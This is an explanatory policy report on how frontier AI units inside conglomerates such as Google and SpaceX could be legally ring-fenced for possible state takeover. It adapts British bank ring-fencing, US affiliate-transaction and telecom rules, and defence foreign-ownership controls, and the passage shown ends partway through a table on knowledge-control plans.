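# Ring-fencing frontier AI units inside technology conglomerates

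## What ring-fencing means and which AI units sit inside larger companies

A ring-fence is a set of rules that keeps one part of a corporate group legally, financially and operationally independent while the parent company still owns it. Britain requires its largest banks to ring-fence their everyday deposit business. Several of the companies that build frontier artificial intelligence, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day, also run search engines, cloud computing services, shops or rockets. The question is whether a ring-fence would let a government take control of only the model-building part of such a group, temporarily or permanently, if it decided it had to.

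The government can order the transfer of a company because a company has shares, a board and a registered name, but an "AI unit", the part of a larger company that researches and trains frontier models, may have none of these.

### What a subsidiary is, and whom it protects

A company is a legal entity, which means it can own property, make contracts and be sued in its own name. If a bakery's founder has set it up as a company, that company owns the ovens, holds the lease and owes the flour bill. Suppose the founder now wants to open a café. She can put some tables at the front of the shop and ask one of the bakers to run them. The café is then a division of the bakery company. It has a name, a manager and perhaps its own line in the accounts, but any property or debts belong to the bakery company. Alternatively, she can have the bakery company set up a second company, hold all its shares,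 and let it rent the premises next door. The café is then a subsidiary, and the bakery company is its parent.

If the café is a division and a customer falls ill and wins a large claim, the ovens are at risk. If the café is a subsidiary, the customer can ordinarily collect only from what the café company owns, and the parent loses only the money it put in. This protection, called limited liability, usually holds, but there are exceptions. A parent that guaranteed the café's rent has to pay it if the café doesn't, and courts occasionally hold owners liable for the debts of a company they used as a sham.

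Limited liability also works in only one direction. It protects the bakery from the café's debts, but it doesn't protect the café from the bakery, which appoints the café's directors, takes its profits and can decide that all its bread will come from the bakery's ovens. If the town council seized the café company, it would get some tables, a lease and a coffee machine. The bakery would still control the bread, the bookkeeper and the till software, and could withdraw them the same day. A ring-fence is meant to protect the café from the bakery's decisions and let it keep running without the bakery's support.

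### From division to full separation

Corporate arrangements range from an internal division to full separation. Suppose a bakery owns a café. If the café is a few tables at the front of the shop, it is an internal division. If it is a separate company next door, it is a subsidiary, which the council can name in an order but with little assurance that the café will work afterwards. If it is a ring-fenced subsidiary, the bakery still owns it, but outside rules limit what the bakery may do with it. The café must have its own manager, its own oven or a contract for bread on the terms two strangers would agree (arm's-length terms), and enough cash to open tomorrow if the bakery closes tonight. Under full separation, the bakery sells the café or hands its shares to someone else, and the two businesses no longer have a common parent.

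Google's reshuffle of August 2026 illustrates most of this scale. Google DeepMind is run as a division. Its new head, Koray Kavukcuoglu, is a senior vice-president who reports to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside*. Hassabis, who became the unit's chairman, also leads Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery business that is a separate company under Google's parent, Alphabet. Jeff Dean, until then Google's chief scientist, left with several colleagues to found Discovery Loop, an independent public benefit corporation (a company whose charter commits it to a public purpose as well as to profit).

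Google will invest in Discovery Loop and supply its cloud computing, so a business can leave the group altogether and still run on the group's computers. Ring-fencing is the one arrangement Google does not use, and none of the other frontier developers seems to use it either.

### Where frontier AI sits in late 2026

SpaceX is the most confusing case but also the best documented, because companies that sell shares to the public have to publish disclosures.

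SpaceX agreed in January 2026 to buy xAI, which Elon Musk founded in 2023 and which makes the Grok models. Under SpaceX's *Agreement and Plan of Merger and Reorganization* (2026), SpaceX created two empty Nevada companies to carry out the purchase. The first merged into xAI, making SpaceX xAI's only owner. Immediately afterwards, xAI merged into the second, a limited liability company that took the name X.AI Holdings LLC. The old corporation ceased to exist, and its business passed to X.AI Holdings, which SpaceX wholly owned.

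According to Reuters' *The sale of xAI comes with tax, financial and legal benefits* (2026), which drew on people familiar with the deal, the structure avoided the repayment of billions of dollars of debt, gave shareholders a tax advantage and shielded SpaceX from xAI's legal liabilities. Protection from liability is also the bakery's reason for putting the café in its own company, though here the group is worth $1.25 trillion. These reasons had nothing to do with governments, but the structure also left a company that a government could name in an order.

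It is less clear how far limited liability protects the rest of a group from regulators. SpaceX warned investors that it could lose access to some markets because of inquiries into sexualised images made with its AI products. The Jerusalem Post noted in April 2026 that nobody could say whether such action would affect all of SpaceX or only xAI. Limited liability restrains people with claims for money, but it does not restrain a regulator in the same way.

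Musk then announced on 6 May that "xAI will be dissolved as a separate company" and would just be SpaceXAI, the AI products of SpaceX (Bernama, *Musk says xAI to no longer operate as separate company*, 2026). The new name became official in July (Moon, *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*, 2026). In October, Musk said he would change it to SpaceXSI, after President Trump began urging people to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (Reuters, *Musk says he will rename SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI*, 2026).

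Yet a separate company still exists. SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026), dated 27 October, names SpaceX Super Intelligence LLC, a Nevada company, as the party that contracts with Grok's users. The name alone does not show whether this is X.AI Holdings renamed or a subsidiary of it. Most likely, Musk was talking about how SpaceX would run and brand the business, and a legal shell survived. If so, SpaceX's AI unit is legally a subsidiary but is run much like a division.

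Even the legal entity is a poor match for the AI unit. In SpaceX's *S-1/A* (2026), the prospectus for its share sale, "xAI" means X.AI Holdings LLC and its subsidiaries, while the "AI segment" means the AI computing business, Grok and the social network X. A segment is a category for reporting results to investors and need not match any one company. xAI had bought X in March 2025, so an order against X.AI Holdings would probably include a social network the state did not want to run. The order might also miss things the state did want, because under the October terms the rights in the service belong to the Nevada company "and our affiliates", meaning other companies under the same owner. The group's structure may also change again, as SpaceX's *Form 10-Q* (2026), its report for the quarter to September, mentions that it is evaluating a possible combination with Tesla, Musk's car company.

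Google DeepMind is, for practical purposes, a division. The British company that Google bought in 2014 is a legal entity that has long filed its own accounts, but the present unit also includes researchers who came from inside Google. Seizing the British company would therefore capture only a fraction of the unit.

Meta, Microsoft and Amazon also appear to build their models in divisions. Each has presented its AI group as an organisation inside the company under a senior executive, and none is known to have put the work into a subsidiary with its own board. This is the least certain part of this section, because a large company can hold patents, employment contracts or a data centre in a subsidiary without publicising it, and a government would need the internal records to know.

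OpenAI and Anthropic are not part of conglomerates. Both are public benefit corporations, and a non-profit foundation controls OpenAI. Nearly the whole of each company is the AI unit, so the question of taking only part of it hardly arises. Neither is self-sufficient, though. Microsoft holds a large minority stake in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have both invested in Anthropic. Bernama reported that Anthropic also signed an agreement in May 2026 to use Colossus 1, one of SpaceX's data centres. A state that took over SpaceX's AI business could therefore end up providing a data centre to Anthropic.

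| AI unit or developer | Parent | Legal form of the AI unit | Other businesses in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Alphabet, through Google | In practice a division; an older British company covers part of it | Search, advertising, cloud, YouTube, Android |
| Meta's AI organisation | Meta | Apparently a division | Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp |
| Microsoft's AI organisation | Microsoft | Apparently a division | Windows, office software, cloud |
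| Amazon's AI organisation | Amazon | Apparently a division | Online shop, deliveries, cloud |
| SpaceXSI, formerly xAI | SpaceX | A subsidiary, which SpaceX runs as part of the group | Rockets, Starlink satellite internet, X |
| OpenAI | No commercial parent | The company itself | None of comparable size |
| Anthropic | None | The company itself | None of comparable size |

### Why a state might want only a part

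Talk of state control over AI developers was mostly theoretical until 2026. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) described one version, a "US National Project" in which the American government races to build advanced AI itself. Barnett and Scher, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that warns of extinction from AI, thought the idea unacceptably dangerous. They also listed, as an unanswered question, how such a project would bring in existing developers.

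Early in 2026 the American defence department fell out with Anthropic, which refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The dispute made nationalisation a practical question, and in February it included a threat to use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industrial mobilisation. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* describes what followed. A draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn referred to "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" in connection with superintelligence. In June President Trump spoke of the public taking equity stakes in leading developers, and his administration had already taken one in the chipmaker Intel. An executive order set up a voluntary process for developers to give the government access to new models before release, but did not require a licence.

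The essay arranges these very different kinds of control as stages of escalation. The government first demands test results, incident reports and disclosure of large computing clusters, then attaches conditions to training and release. The next stage brings classified projects, secure facilities and a government claim on computing capacity. Outright nationalisation is a last resort, for a crisis or for when all milder measures have failed. The Cairo Review forecasts that the United States will stop short of nationalisation and treat the developers rather like defence contractors, privately owned and closely supervised. It says a direct takeover would raise questions of compensation, liability, intellectual property and constitutional law that no one could settle quickly.

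That forecast is one analyst's judgement, but it seems sensible, and it makes a takeover more a contingency to prepare for than an imminent policy. Ring-fencing would still be useful, because a crisis is a bad time to find out whose facilities the AI unit relies on. The milder stages would probably also go more smoothly if the unit had its own premises, staff list and accounts.

A government that could not take a conglomerate's AI unit alone would have to take the whole company. If it seized Alphabet to control Google DeepMind, it would also be running the search engine and email service that much of the world uses. Seizing Amazon would also give it a retailer and a delivery fleet, and seizing SpaceX would give it a launch business and a satellite internet service. According to its prospectus, SpaceX has launched more than 80 per cent of the world's mass to orbit each year since 2023, and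 its satellites had about 10.3 million internet subscribers in 164 countries and other markets by March 2026. The government might have to pay the owners for the whole company. Foreign governments would also have views on the takeover, because their citizens use these services.

However, removing an AI unit is no longer a small change for its parent company. SpaceX's rockets and satellites brought in the great majority of its revenue in the first quarter of 2026. By the third quarter, AI revenue had nearly tripled to $7.6 billion and overtaken Starlink's, according to *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026). Some of that revenue comes from leasing computers to others, so the figure overstates the size of the model-building business. Still, a parent that lost its AI business would lose one of the main things its shareholders had paid for.

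Nobody appears to have published a complete design for an AI ring-fence, so any account of one has to borrow from the rules for banks and utilities, and the analogy may fail. Some people would fence the AI unit inside its group, as Britain does with its banks. Others would split it off entirely, and a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders figures in that debate. A third, mixed camp opposes both kinds of separation because its members think the state should control the whole company or none of it. The camps disagree about whether anyone can divide the compute (the chips, data centres and power), the data, the intellectual property and the model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model). They also disagree about whether the staff would stay, whether a state may lawfully take one subsidiary, what separation would cost and how long a fence would last.

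## The case for a fence inside the group: the British bank model

Britain's ring-fence grew out of the bank rescues of 2008, when the government put tens of billions of pounds into failing banks because it was afraid to let them close. A later government asked a commission led by the economist John Vickers to find an alternative. The Independent Commission on Banking's *Final Report* (2011) recommended that banks move their everyday business into a separate subsidiary, which the parent would still own but could no longer run as it pleased. The ring-fence is a useful model for AI because regulators wrote detailed rules for it and five large banking groups have had to follow them.

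### What the commission wanted to protect

In 2008, large British banks did both retail banking (holding people's savings, paying their bills and lending them money) and investment banking (trading securities and serving financial firms around the world). Both businesses often sat in one legal entity, or in several closely connected ones, so large enough trading losses would make the retail bank insolvent too.

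Bankruptcy would have cut people off from their wages and savings. The authorities therefore faced what the commission called an unacceptable choice between supporting the bank's creditors and letting vital services stop. Creditors expected the government to support them, so they lent cheaply to banks that took large risks. The commission wanted to end this unwritten guarantee and to shield retail customers from losses elsewhere.

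Its other aim was to make resolution easier. Resolution is the legal procedure by which an authority takes charge of a failing bank and keeps its essential services running. It usually means splitting the bank up, because deposits and payments must continue while the trading business winds down. The commission doubted that anyone could do this in a crisis unless the bank had prepared. It wanted the authorities to be confident that they could isolate the retail bank "in a matter of days" and keep it open without using public money to cover its losses. Resolution powers apply first to legal entities, so the retail bank had to be a separate company.

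Royal Bank of Scotland illustrates the commission's argument. The bank bought most of the Dutch bank ABN AMRO, largely with borrowed money, and at the end of 2007 its equity (the shareholders' money, which absorbs losses) was only 1.2 per cent of its assets. Most of its losses then came from its global markets business. Shareholders put in another £12 billion, which was not enough, and the government added £45 billion. The commission argued that with a fence, the authorities could have sold the retail bank or taken it into temporary public ownership, and wound down the rest at no public cost.

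Temporary public ownership of one subsidiary is close to what a state might want for an AI unit. However, the commission was reconstructing events to support its own proposal. None of the groups with a ring-fenced bank has failed since the rules took effect, so nobody has had to isolate one in a few days. The commission also gave the fence its lowest rating for Northern Rock, a mortgage lender that failed because it lost its funding. In that case it relied mainly on stricter rules about capital and ready cash.

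### Why a fence and not a split

Many people told the commission that a fence did not go far enough. They argued that the parts of a banking group survive or fail together, because customers who see one part fail will abandon the others. They also argued that managers of a jointly owned group will always look for ways around the rules, since the group profits from close links.

The commission accepted that companies in a group share a reputation but thought this could also help the retail bank. A parent worried about its reputation will usually rescue a subsidiary in trouble. If British mortgages went bad while the rest of banking did well, more retail banks would fail under full separation, because they would have no parent to rescue them. To deal with the managers' incentives, the commission relied on independent boards, which British utilities already had. Wessex Water, a regional water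 company, survived the collapse of its American parent Enron, and the commission cited evidence that its independent board was crucial.

Full separation also looked more expensive. It would stop a group from moving spare capital between its businesses and make it harder to sell a customer services from both sides of the fence. European law was another obstacle, because Britain could not easily have stopped a bank from another member state that did both kinds of banking from buying a British retail bank. That objection lapsed when Britain left the European Union. The commission's last argument, which has held up better, was that the state should impose only as much separation as the public needs, then let the owners decide whether keeping both businesses is still worthwhile.

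Some banks thought even a fence was too much. Barclays argued that putting the shared computers and support staff into a separate company, which could keep running if any part of the group failed, would be enough. The commission agreed that this would help but said it was not enough, because the traders' losses and the customers' deposits would still be on the same balance sheet.

### The original rules

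Parliament adopted the plan in the *Financial Services (Banking Reform) Act 2013*. The Treasury and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, wrote the detailed rules, and the regime took full effect on 1 January 2019.

The duty to ring-fence originally applied to banks with more than £25 billion of deposits from individuals and small businesses. Ministers raised the threshold to £35 billion in 2025. HM Treasury's *Safeguarding Stability, Enabling Growth* (2026) lists five groups with ring-fenced banks: Barclays, HSBC, Lloyds, NatWest (formerly the Royal Bank of Scotland group) and Santander.

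Those deposits must sit inside the fence, along with the accounts' overdrafts and the services for paying in, withdrawing and making payments. The commission had decided that a service belonged inside if an interruption of up to about a week would do serious economic harm and customers could not reasonably plan for one. Mortgages did not meet this test, because a borrower whose lender fails keeps the house and can usually find the next loan elsewhere. Very rich customers, who tend to have several banks, could keep their deposits outside. Under the commission's plan, ordinary banking for large companies could go on either side.

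A ring-fenced bank may not deal in investments on its own account, apart from exceptions such as protecting itself against changes in interest rates. It also may not lend to most other financial firms because, as HM Treasury explains, such loans would expose it indirectly to the markets in which it may not trade. In *The implementation of ring-fencing* (2015), the Prudential Regulation Authority said it did not expect a company that carries on barred activities, such as an investment bank, to have ownership rights in a ring-fenced bank. The two banks are therefore usually sister companies under one holding company.

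The board rules, like most of the others, are in the chapters that follow the PRA Rulebook's *Application and Definitions*. The chair must be independent and may not chair the board of a group company outside the fence. At least half of the remaining directors must be independent, so a board of eleven needs six independent members, including the chair. No more than a third of the board may be employees or directors of companies elsewhere in the group. A director does not count as independent if the group employed them in the past five years or they had a material business relationship with it in the past three. The bank also needs its own chief risk officer and its own head of internal audit.

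Limits on dealings with affiliates stop the group from using the retail bank as a source of cheap money. The commission wanted the bank to treat its affiliates like unrelated companies, which at the time meant lending them no more than 25 per cent of its capital, or 50 per cent against the safest collateral. The PRA Rulebook requires the bank to manage its dealings with affiliates by the same standards as those with outsiders, as far as reasonably practicable. Every transaction with the rest of the group must be on arm's-length terms, and the bank's board must review its policy on this at least once a year. The bank must also avoid depending on the rest of the group for income, and it must notify the regulator before it pays its parent a dividend.

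Chapter 9 of the rules covers the other things a bank needs to operate, such as computers, buildings and support staff. The bank may regularly take services from a group company only if that company is inside the fence or does nothing except supply services. The PRA's *Ring-fenced bodies* (2026) notes that the rule has no minimum size, so it hinders even the sharing of property managers and junior lawyers. For its core business, the bank must also have contracts that no supplier can end, suspend or materially alter because of what another group company does or because that company runs short of money. In July 2026 the PRA proposed deleting Chapter 9 and relying on newer rules about continuity.

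Under a separate rule, the bank must, as far as reasonably practicable, avoid depending on any employee who might become unavailable if another group company went bankrupt. It may still pay its staff in the group's shares.

### How the banks moved customers, contracts and staff

A bank would need every depositor's consent to move their accounts to another company, unless a legal procedure moved all the accounts at once. Parliament created such a procedure, the ring-fencing transfer scheme, and the High Court's *Barclays Bank Plc, Re* (2017) sets out how it works.

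The bank first needed the PRA's consent to go to court. Before consenting, the PRA had to consider a report from an expert it had approved. The expert assessed who else was likely to be harmed by the transfer scheme and whether the harm was greater than necessary. Anyone who claimed the scheme would harm them, including an employee, could file a written statement and be heard. The judge then decided whether the scheme was appropriate in all the circumstances.

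Barclays was the first bank to finish the process. It wanted two banks under the same parent that would operate "alongside, but independently from, one another" (Barclays, 2018). It created a new company, Barclays Bank UK PLC, and moved the retail business into it. *Petitions to Transfer Business*, the official notice in The Gazette, lists deposits, mortgages, payment cards, personal loans and banking for smaller companies as part of the transfer. It also lists contracts that went to the group's service company.

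About 25,000 staff transferred to the new bank in September 2017, and it lent them back to the old one until it opened on 1 April 2018. Most of the businesses followed in 2018, with 24 million customers and £254 billion of assets, according to Barclays.

The court approved the scheme on 9 March 2018. There had been concern that the split would weaken the staff pension scheme, but the judge thought this unlikely because the old bank faced no material risk of insolvency, according to Pinsent Masons' *Barclays becomes first UK bank to receive ring-fencing approval*. Another principle in the ruling, according to the legal blog Corporate Law and Governance (2018), is that the bank's own board chooses the design of a scheme, even though many designs might comply and might affect people differently.

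The banks chose different designs. HSBC, like Barclays, moved its retail business into a new bank. Lloyds, which was already mostly a retail bank, moved the barred business out, and Santander shifted business between its existing banks. HSBC had also transferred 18,000 employees to a service company by 2015, according to Business Recorder's *Barclays to overhaul back office operations to cope with ring-fencing*.

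Barclays opened its new bank six and a half years after the commission's final report. That is too long to build a fence during a crisis, although the authorities might be able to use a finished one within days.

### An AI version, clause by clause

The clauses in the table below adapt the British rules for this report. They do not come from any published proposal, and their numbers are only illustrations.

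| British rule | Clause for an AI unit |
|---|---|
| Deposit threshold | The duty applies to a group that trains a model with more than a set amount of computing and earns at least a tenth of its revenue from other businesses. |
| Activities required inside | The AI unit becomes a separate company. It holds the frontier model weights and training code, and it employs the people who research, train, test and secure the models. |
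| Activities barred inside | Search, advertising, shops, social networks, rockets and the sale of cloud computing stay outside. |
| Middle zone | Chatbots and other products built on the models may go on either side. |
| Board | The chair and at least half of the other directors are independent, and no more than a third of the board comes from the rest of the group. The unit has its own heads of safety, security and audit. |
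| Limits on money from affiliates | The unit holds enough cash to run for two months without its parent and reports how much of its income comes from the group. |
| Arm's-length terms | The unit pays the rest of the group what an outside customer would pay for the same computing, and charges the group for its models on the same basis. |
| Chapter 9 | The unit owns its essential systems, or gets them from outsiders or from a service company. No supplier may cut it off because a state has taken control of it. |

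Deposits made a good trigger because they measured what needed protection, and the banks already counted them. The nearest equivalent for AI is the computing used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act already uses a threshold of 10^25 operations to pick out the models that face its strictest duties. But a computing threshold goes out of date much faster than a deposit threshold. Britain has changed its threshold once since 2019, while an AI regulator would probably have to revise its own every year. The revenue test is there to exempt companies such as Anthropic, which have no other large business to protect.

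Enforcement would be harder than it was for banks. Taking deposits already required a licence, so the regulator could refuse one to any large bank that stayed outside the rules. The United States does not license the training of frontier models, so an AI ring-fence there would need either a licensing requirement or a new legal duty with its own penalties.

The commission's test for what belongs inside the fence gives the wrong answer for AI, because hardly anyone would suffer if a research team stopped work for a week. A better test is what a government-appointed manager would need on the first morning to continue, pause or inspect a model's training. In the table, the security staff therefore go inside the fence, and the chatbot can go on either side.

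Under the board clause, the head of Google DeepMind, for example, would report to the unit's own board instead of Google's chief executive. Finding directors might be difficult. Google, Microsoft and Amazon employ, supply or buy from much of the technology industry, so the British definition of independence would exclude many people who understand the work.

The money clause addresses the opposite danger from the British one. A retail bank is in danger if it has lent its parent too much, whereas an AI unit is more likely to depend on its parent's money and be in danger if the parent stops paying. The two months come from a separate British rule on continuity, which requires companies that supply critical services to a bank in their own group to have access to cash for at least a sixth of their annual overheads, according to the PRA. Two months may be too short for a unit with very large computing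 bills. The clause requires only a report on how much the unit depends on the group for income. An AI unit probably couldn't meet the British rule against such dependence, because the parent may be its biggest customer, through the parent's own products.

Arm's-length prices for computing should be fairly easy to find, because the parents also sell it to outsiders. SpaceX, for example, has agreed to let Anthropic use one of its data centres. But a price does not guarantee supply, and the clause modelled on Chapter 9 would matter most on the day of a takeover. Barclays's 2011 proposal for a service company may suit AI better than it suited banking. The commission rejected it because a service company leaves all the debts on one balance sheet. But a state that takes over an AI unit would worry less about the group's debts than about its data centres, so a service company could provide much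 of the protection that a fence would.

The law would also need its own version of the transfer scheme, and what should be moved would depend on the company. Google would have to follow Barclays and move its researchers, contracts and models into a new company. SpaceX might do better to follow Lloyds. Its AI business already shares a subsidiary with the social network X, so SpaceX could move X out and leave the AI unit where it is.

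### Where the analogy strains

The British rules put a bank's essential services inside the fence and its riskier activities outside, so that the services keep running if the rest of the group fails. An AI fence would instead enclose the activity that worries the state, leaving outside the services that the public relies on, such as email, search and satellite internet. It would let the state take over the fenced unit, perhaps to close it.

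How much this matters depends on what the government wants. A government that took over an AI unit to run it, for defence work or as a national project, would need the unit to keep working without its parent, and the British rules would fit fairly well. A government that wanted to halt the training of a dangerous model could switch the unit off easily enough, but it would then have to keep the rest of the group running without the unit's models.

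The British rules help less with that second case. The commission wanted a fence to make both sides of a banking group easier to deal with, but Chapter 9 protects only the supplies of the bank inside the fence. If Google's search engine and office software depended on models from a fenced unit, an order to stop the unit could damage services worldwide. An AI fence would therefore need continuity rules for both the unit and the parent. The parent might have to show that its main services could run for some months on an older model or one from another supplier.

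The fence could instead go around the essential services, leaving the AI unit outside with the other risky businesses. This would be closer to what the commission intended. But Alphabet would then have to fence search, email, maps and its cloud, which make up most of the company, to make one research unit removable. Fencing the AI unit looks like less work, at least where the unit is a small part of the group.

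Another difference is that the bank rules were written for cases where another part of the group has run out of money. By then its managers have little power left, and almost everyone wants the retail bank to carry on. The parent of an AI unit would probably be solvent, have excellent lawyers and oppose the takeover. Some of the British wording would still help, because the ban on cutting off supplies covers another group company's actions as well as its financial troubles. But a regulator would have to plan for a parent that delays, transfers key people or lets equipment run down in the months before a takeover.

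The largest gap is that the commission placed no new limits on sharing information and expertise within a banking group. It counted such sharing as an advantage of a fence over a split. This was reasonable for a bank, because the deposits stay in the retail bank even if the parent keeps a copy of the customer list. But if the parent of an AI unit keeps a copy of the model weights, it still has the model. A state could then take over a perfectly fenced company, with its own board, cash and data centres, while the parent went on running the same model on its own computers.

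## American rules that separate a subsidiary from its owner

A parent that keeps a copy of the model weights can defeat a ring-fence built on the British pattern. American law has other ways to let an owner keep a company while restricting what passes between them. Banking law limits the money that can move between the two. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 required them to have separate staff and to make their contracts with each other public. The Defense Department's rules for foreign-owned contractors also restrict the sharing of knowledge, which makes them the closest existing precedent for an AI unit. No regulator appears to have applied any of these rules to the AI unit of a larger company.

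### Limits on a bank's dealings with its affiliates

An American bank can borrow cheaply, partly because the government insures its deposits. Its parent might want to use that cheap funding elsewhere in the group. The Federal Reserve explained in 2002 that the affiliate rules are meant to limit this, and to limit the bank's risk from dealing with the group.

Congress passed the first version of Section 23A in 1933. Under the current text, in the Federal Reserve's *Section 23A. Relations with affiliates*, a bank's affiliates include any company that controls it and any other company under the same control. A company controls another if it holds at least 25 per cent of any class of its voting shares, chooses most of its directors, or has a controlling influence over its management.

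The law caps "covered transactions", which mostly expose a bank to losses on an affiliate. They include lending to the affiliate, guaranteeing its debts, buying its shares or bonds, and buying assets from it. Loans to anyone else also count if the bank accepts the affiliate's shares or bonds as security, as do some exposures from derivatives and securities lending. The total may not exceed 10 per cent of the bank's capital for any one affiliate, or 20 per cent for all affiliates together. Capital here is roughly the loss-absorbing money that regulators recognise, plus reserves for bad loans.

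Suppose a bank has $1 billion of capital, and its parent also owns a mortgage lender, a leasing company and a stockbroker. The bank may have up to $100 million of covered transactions with each of them, but only $200 million in total. It lends the mortgage lender $60 million and gives it a $30 million credit line. Under the Federal Reserve's *Transactions Between Member Banks and Their Affiliates (Regulation W)* (2002), the whole line counts, even if the mortgage lender has drawn only a third of it. That leaves $10 million for the mortgage lender. The bank then buys $80 million of loans from the leasing company, which brings the group's total to $170 million. The bank can now lend the stockbroker only $30 million, even though the stockbroker has had nothing so far.

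The bank also needs collateral, meaning assets it can take if the affiliate doesn't repay. For the $60 million loan, the mortgage lender could pledge $60 million of US government bonds or $78 million of real estate, because the collateral must be worth 100 per cent of the loan if it is government bonds and 130 per cent if it is real estate. The bank can't avoid the caps by lending through an outsider. If it lends a customer the money to buy an office from the leasing company, the loan counts towards the caps because the money ends up with an affiliate.

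The Federal Reserve's *Section 23B. Restrictions on Transactions with Affiliates* sets out a companion law of 1987, which requires a bank to deal with its affiliates on market terms. The terms must be at least as good for the bank as those of a comparable deal with an outsider. If there is no comparable deal, they must be terms the bank would offer an outsider in good faith. The law covers more kinds of transaction than the caps do, including assets the bank sells to affiliates, services it supplies to them and rent it pays them, but it doesn't limit the amounts.

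Suppose an AI unit has $10 billion of capital and a similar law caps its covered transactions with its parent at 10 per cent of that, or $1 billion. The cap would apply to a loan to the parent or a guarantee of the parent's data-centre debts, so a parent in trouble could not borrow all the unit's cash. It would also apply to chips the unit bought from the parent. But if the unit paid the parent $8 billion a year to rent computers, the rent would not count towards the cap and would only have to be on market terms. The unit could comply with both laws and still do all its work in the parent's data centres.

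A cap could apply directly to the share of the unit's computing that the parent supplies. If the unit uses 100,000 chips and 85,000 belong to the parent, that share is 85 per cent. A 20 per cent cap would require the unit to find 65,000 chips elsewhere. Congress chose 20 per cent to contain losses on loans, so the figure has no special merit here.

Even a well-chosen cap of either kind would do little to stop the unit from passing its model to its parent. If the unit gives its parent a copy of the weights, it keeps its cash and computers and has made no loan that could go bad. The bank caps do not cover sales to affiliates. The market-terms law would stop the unit from giving the copy away, but not from selling it at a fair price. That price would be largely guesswork, because developers seldom sell the weights of their best closed models.

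Transfers from the parent to the unit could also go uncounted. Regulation W values an asset that a bank receives from an affiliate by what the bank gives in return. In one of its examples, an affiliate transfers property worth $200,000 to a bank, which pays nothing but takes on a $50,000 mortgage, so the transaction is valued at $50,000. By the same method, training code that a parent gave its AI unit for free would be valued at zero. If engineers explained a method to each other informally, that wouldn't count as a transaction.

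### Separate staff and public contracts for telephone companies

The Bell operating companies were the regional telephone companies that came out of AT&T's old monopoly. In 1996 Congress was willing to let them sell long-distance calls, but their long-distance rivals needed the same local lines to reach customers. A Bell company could have favoured its own long-distance business or subsidised it from local bills, so section 272 of the Communications Act required it to put the new business in a separate affiliate.

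The U.S. Code's *Separate affiliate; safeguards* required the affiliate to have its own books, officers, directors and employees. The affiliate could not borrow on terms that let its creditors claim the telephone company's assets. The later ring-fence around Oncor, a Texas electricity grid company, also separates debts. All dealings between the affiliate and the telephone company had to be at arm's length, in writing and open to public inspection. Every two years an independent auditor checked compliance at the company's expense, and regulators published the results.

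The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone companies, also barred the affiliate and the telephone company from jointly owning transmission and switching facilities, or the land and buildings they occupied (Code of Federal Regulations, *Structural and transactional requirements*, 2014).

Although regulators later relaxed section 272, several of its requirements would be useful in an AI fence. If joint ownership were banned, an AI unit and its parent could still each own data centres and rent them to each other, but a state taking over the unit would know which machines came with it. The state could learn from written contracts what the unit bought from the group, at what price and for how long. These contracts would probably have to go to a regulator instead of the public, since a foreign spy could also use them to find out where the training happens.

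The staffing rule is stricter than the British one, which lets a bank rely on people employed by a service company. The American rule would stop a researcher from splitting the week between the AI unit and the search engine.

Record-keeping would be a small part of the burden compared with duplicating staff and equipment. The FCC estimated in the Federal Register (1997) that the rules on separate books would take each company about 6,056 hours, roughly a year's work for three people. An audit every two years would also be too infrequent for AI, since a developer may replace its leading model several times between audits.

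Section 272 did cover information, but its rule would be wrong for model weights. A telephone company could not discriminate between its affiliate and anyone else when it supplied goods, services, facilities or information. It could therefore share technical details with the affiliate if it treated competitors equally, which makes sense when the aim is fair competition. Applied to an AI unit, the same rule would let Google DeepMind give its weights to Google's search business if it offered them to rivals too, whereas a government worried about dangerous models would rather keep the weights in one place.

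### Contractors with foreign owners

The Defense Department buys from many American companies that belong to foreign ones, and some of the work involves secrets. The department's *National Industrial Security Program* (2014), an earlier version of the rules, explained that an owner can decide who gets paid, which contracts the company pursues and who sees the information that comes with them. A foreign owner could therefore use its ordinary corporate authority to ask for the secrets. The parent of an AI unit has the same authority over the unit's models.

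Under the current rule, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Foreign ownership, control, or influence (FOCI)*, a company is under FOCI if a foreign interest has the power to direct it in a way that could expose classified information or harm classified work, even if nobody has used that power. Such a company normally gets no access to classified information until it has agreed protective measures with the government. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) handles most of these cases and describes the standard agreements in its *Mitigation Agreements*.

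A special security agreement leaves the foreign owner with a say in the business. The board has three outside directors, one or two of the company's officers, and one or two inside directors who represent the owner. The outside directors and the officers must be American citizens with security clearances. The outside directors must outnumber the inside ones, according to a 2023 briefing from NDIA, a defence industry association. The owner's representatives can discuss budgets and products but can't see classified information. Before giving the company the most sensitive material, such as top-secret documents, the government may also have to determine that doing so is consistent with the national interest.

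A proxy agreement goes much further. The owner keeps the shares but transfers the voting rights to three American citizens approved by the government. These proxy holders run the company almost as if they owned it, and the owner has nobody on the board. They need the owner's consent only to sell a substantial part of the company's assets, pledge its shares, merge or reorganise it, dissolve it or file for bankruptcy. In return, the company can work on classified information of any kind. A voting trust is nearly identical, except that the trustees also hold legal title to the shares.

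Proxy holders and outside directors must never have been involved with the company, its owner or its affiliates. The British five-year limit is milder. At Google DeepMind, the American test would exclude anyone who had ever worked for Google.

A proxy agreement around an AI unit would achieve part of a state takeover in advance, because the parent's managers would already have lost their votes. But the proxy holders would not be government officials, so a state would need a separate legal power to direct them. If the state wanted to close the unit permanently, the owner could veto its dissolution.

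### The plans that control knowledge

A new board would achieve little if the owner's engineers could still log in to the company's network. DCSA therefore requires written plans for daily contact between the company and its affiliates, and it described five of these plans on its website in 2020. The last column of the table applies each plan to an AI unit and does not come from an official source.

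| Plan | What it controls at a foreign-owned contractor | What it might control at an AI unit |
|---|---|---|
| Technology control plan | Access to classified and export-controlled information by affiliates, visitors and employees who are not American citizens | Access to model weights, training code and unpublished research |
| Electronic communications plan | Email, telephone and video calls, and network links with affiliates | Shared code libraries, chat systems and administrator accounts |
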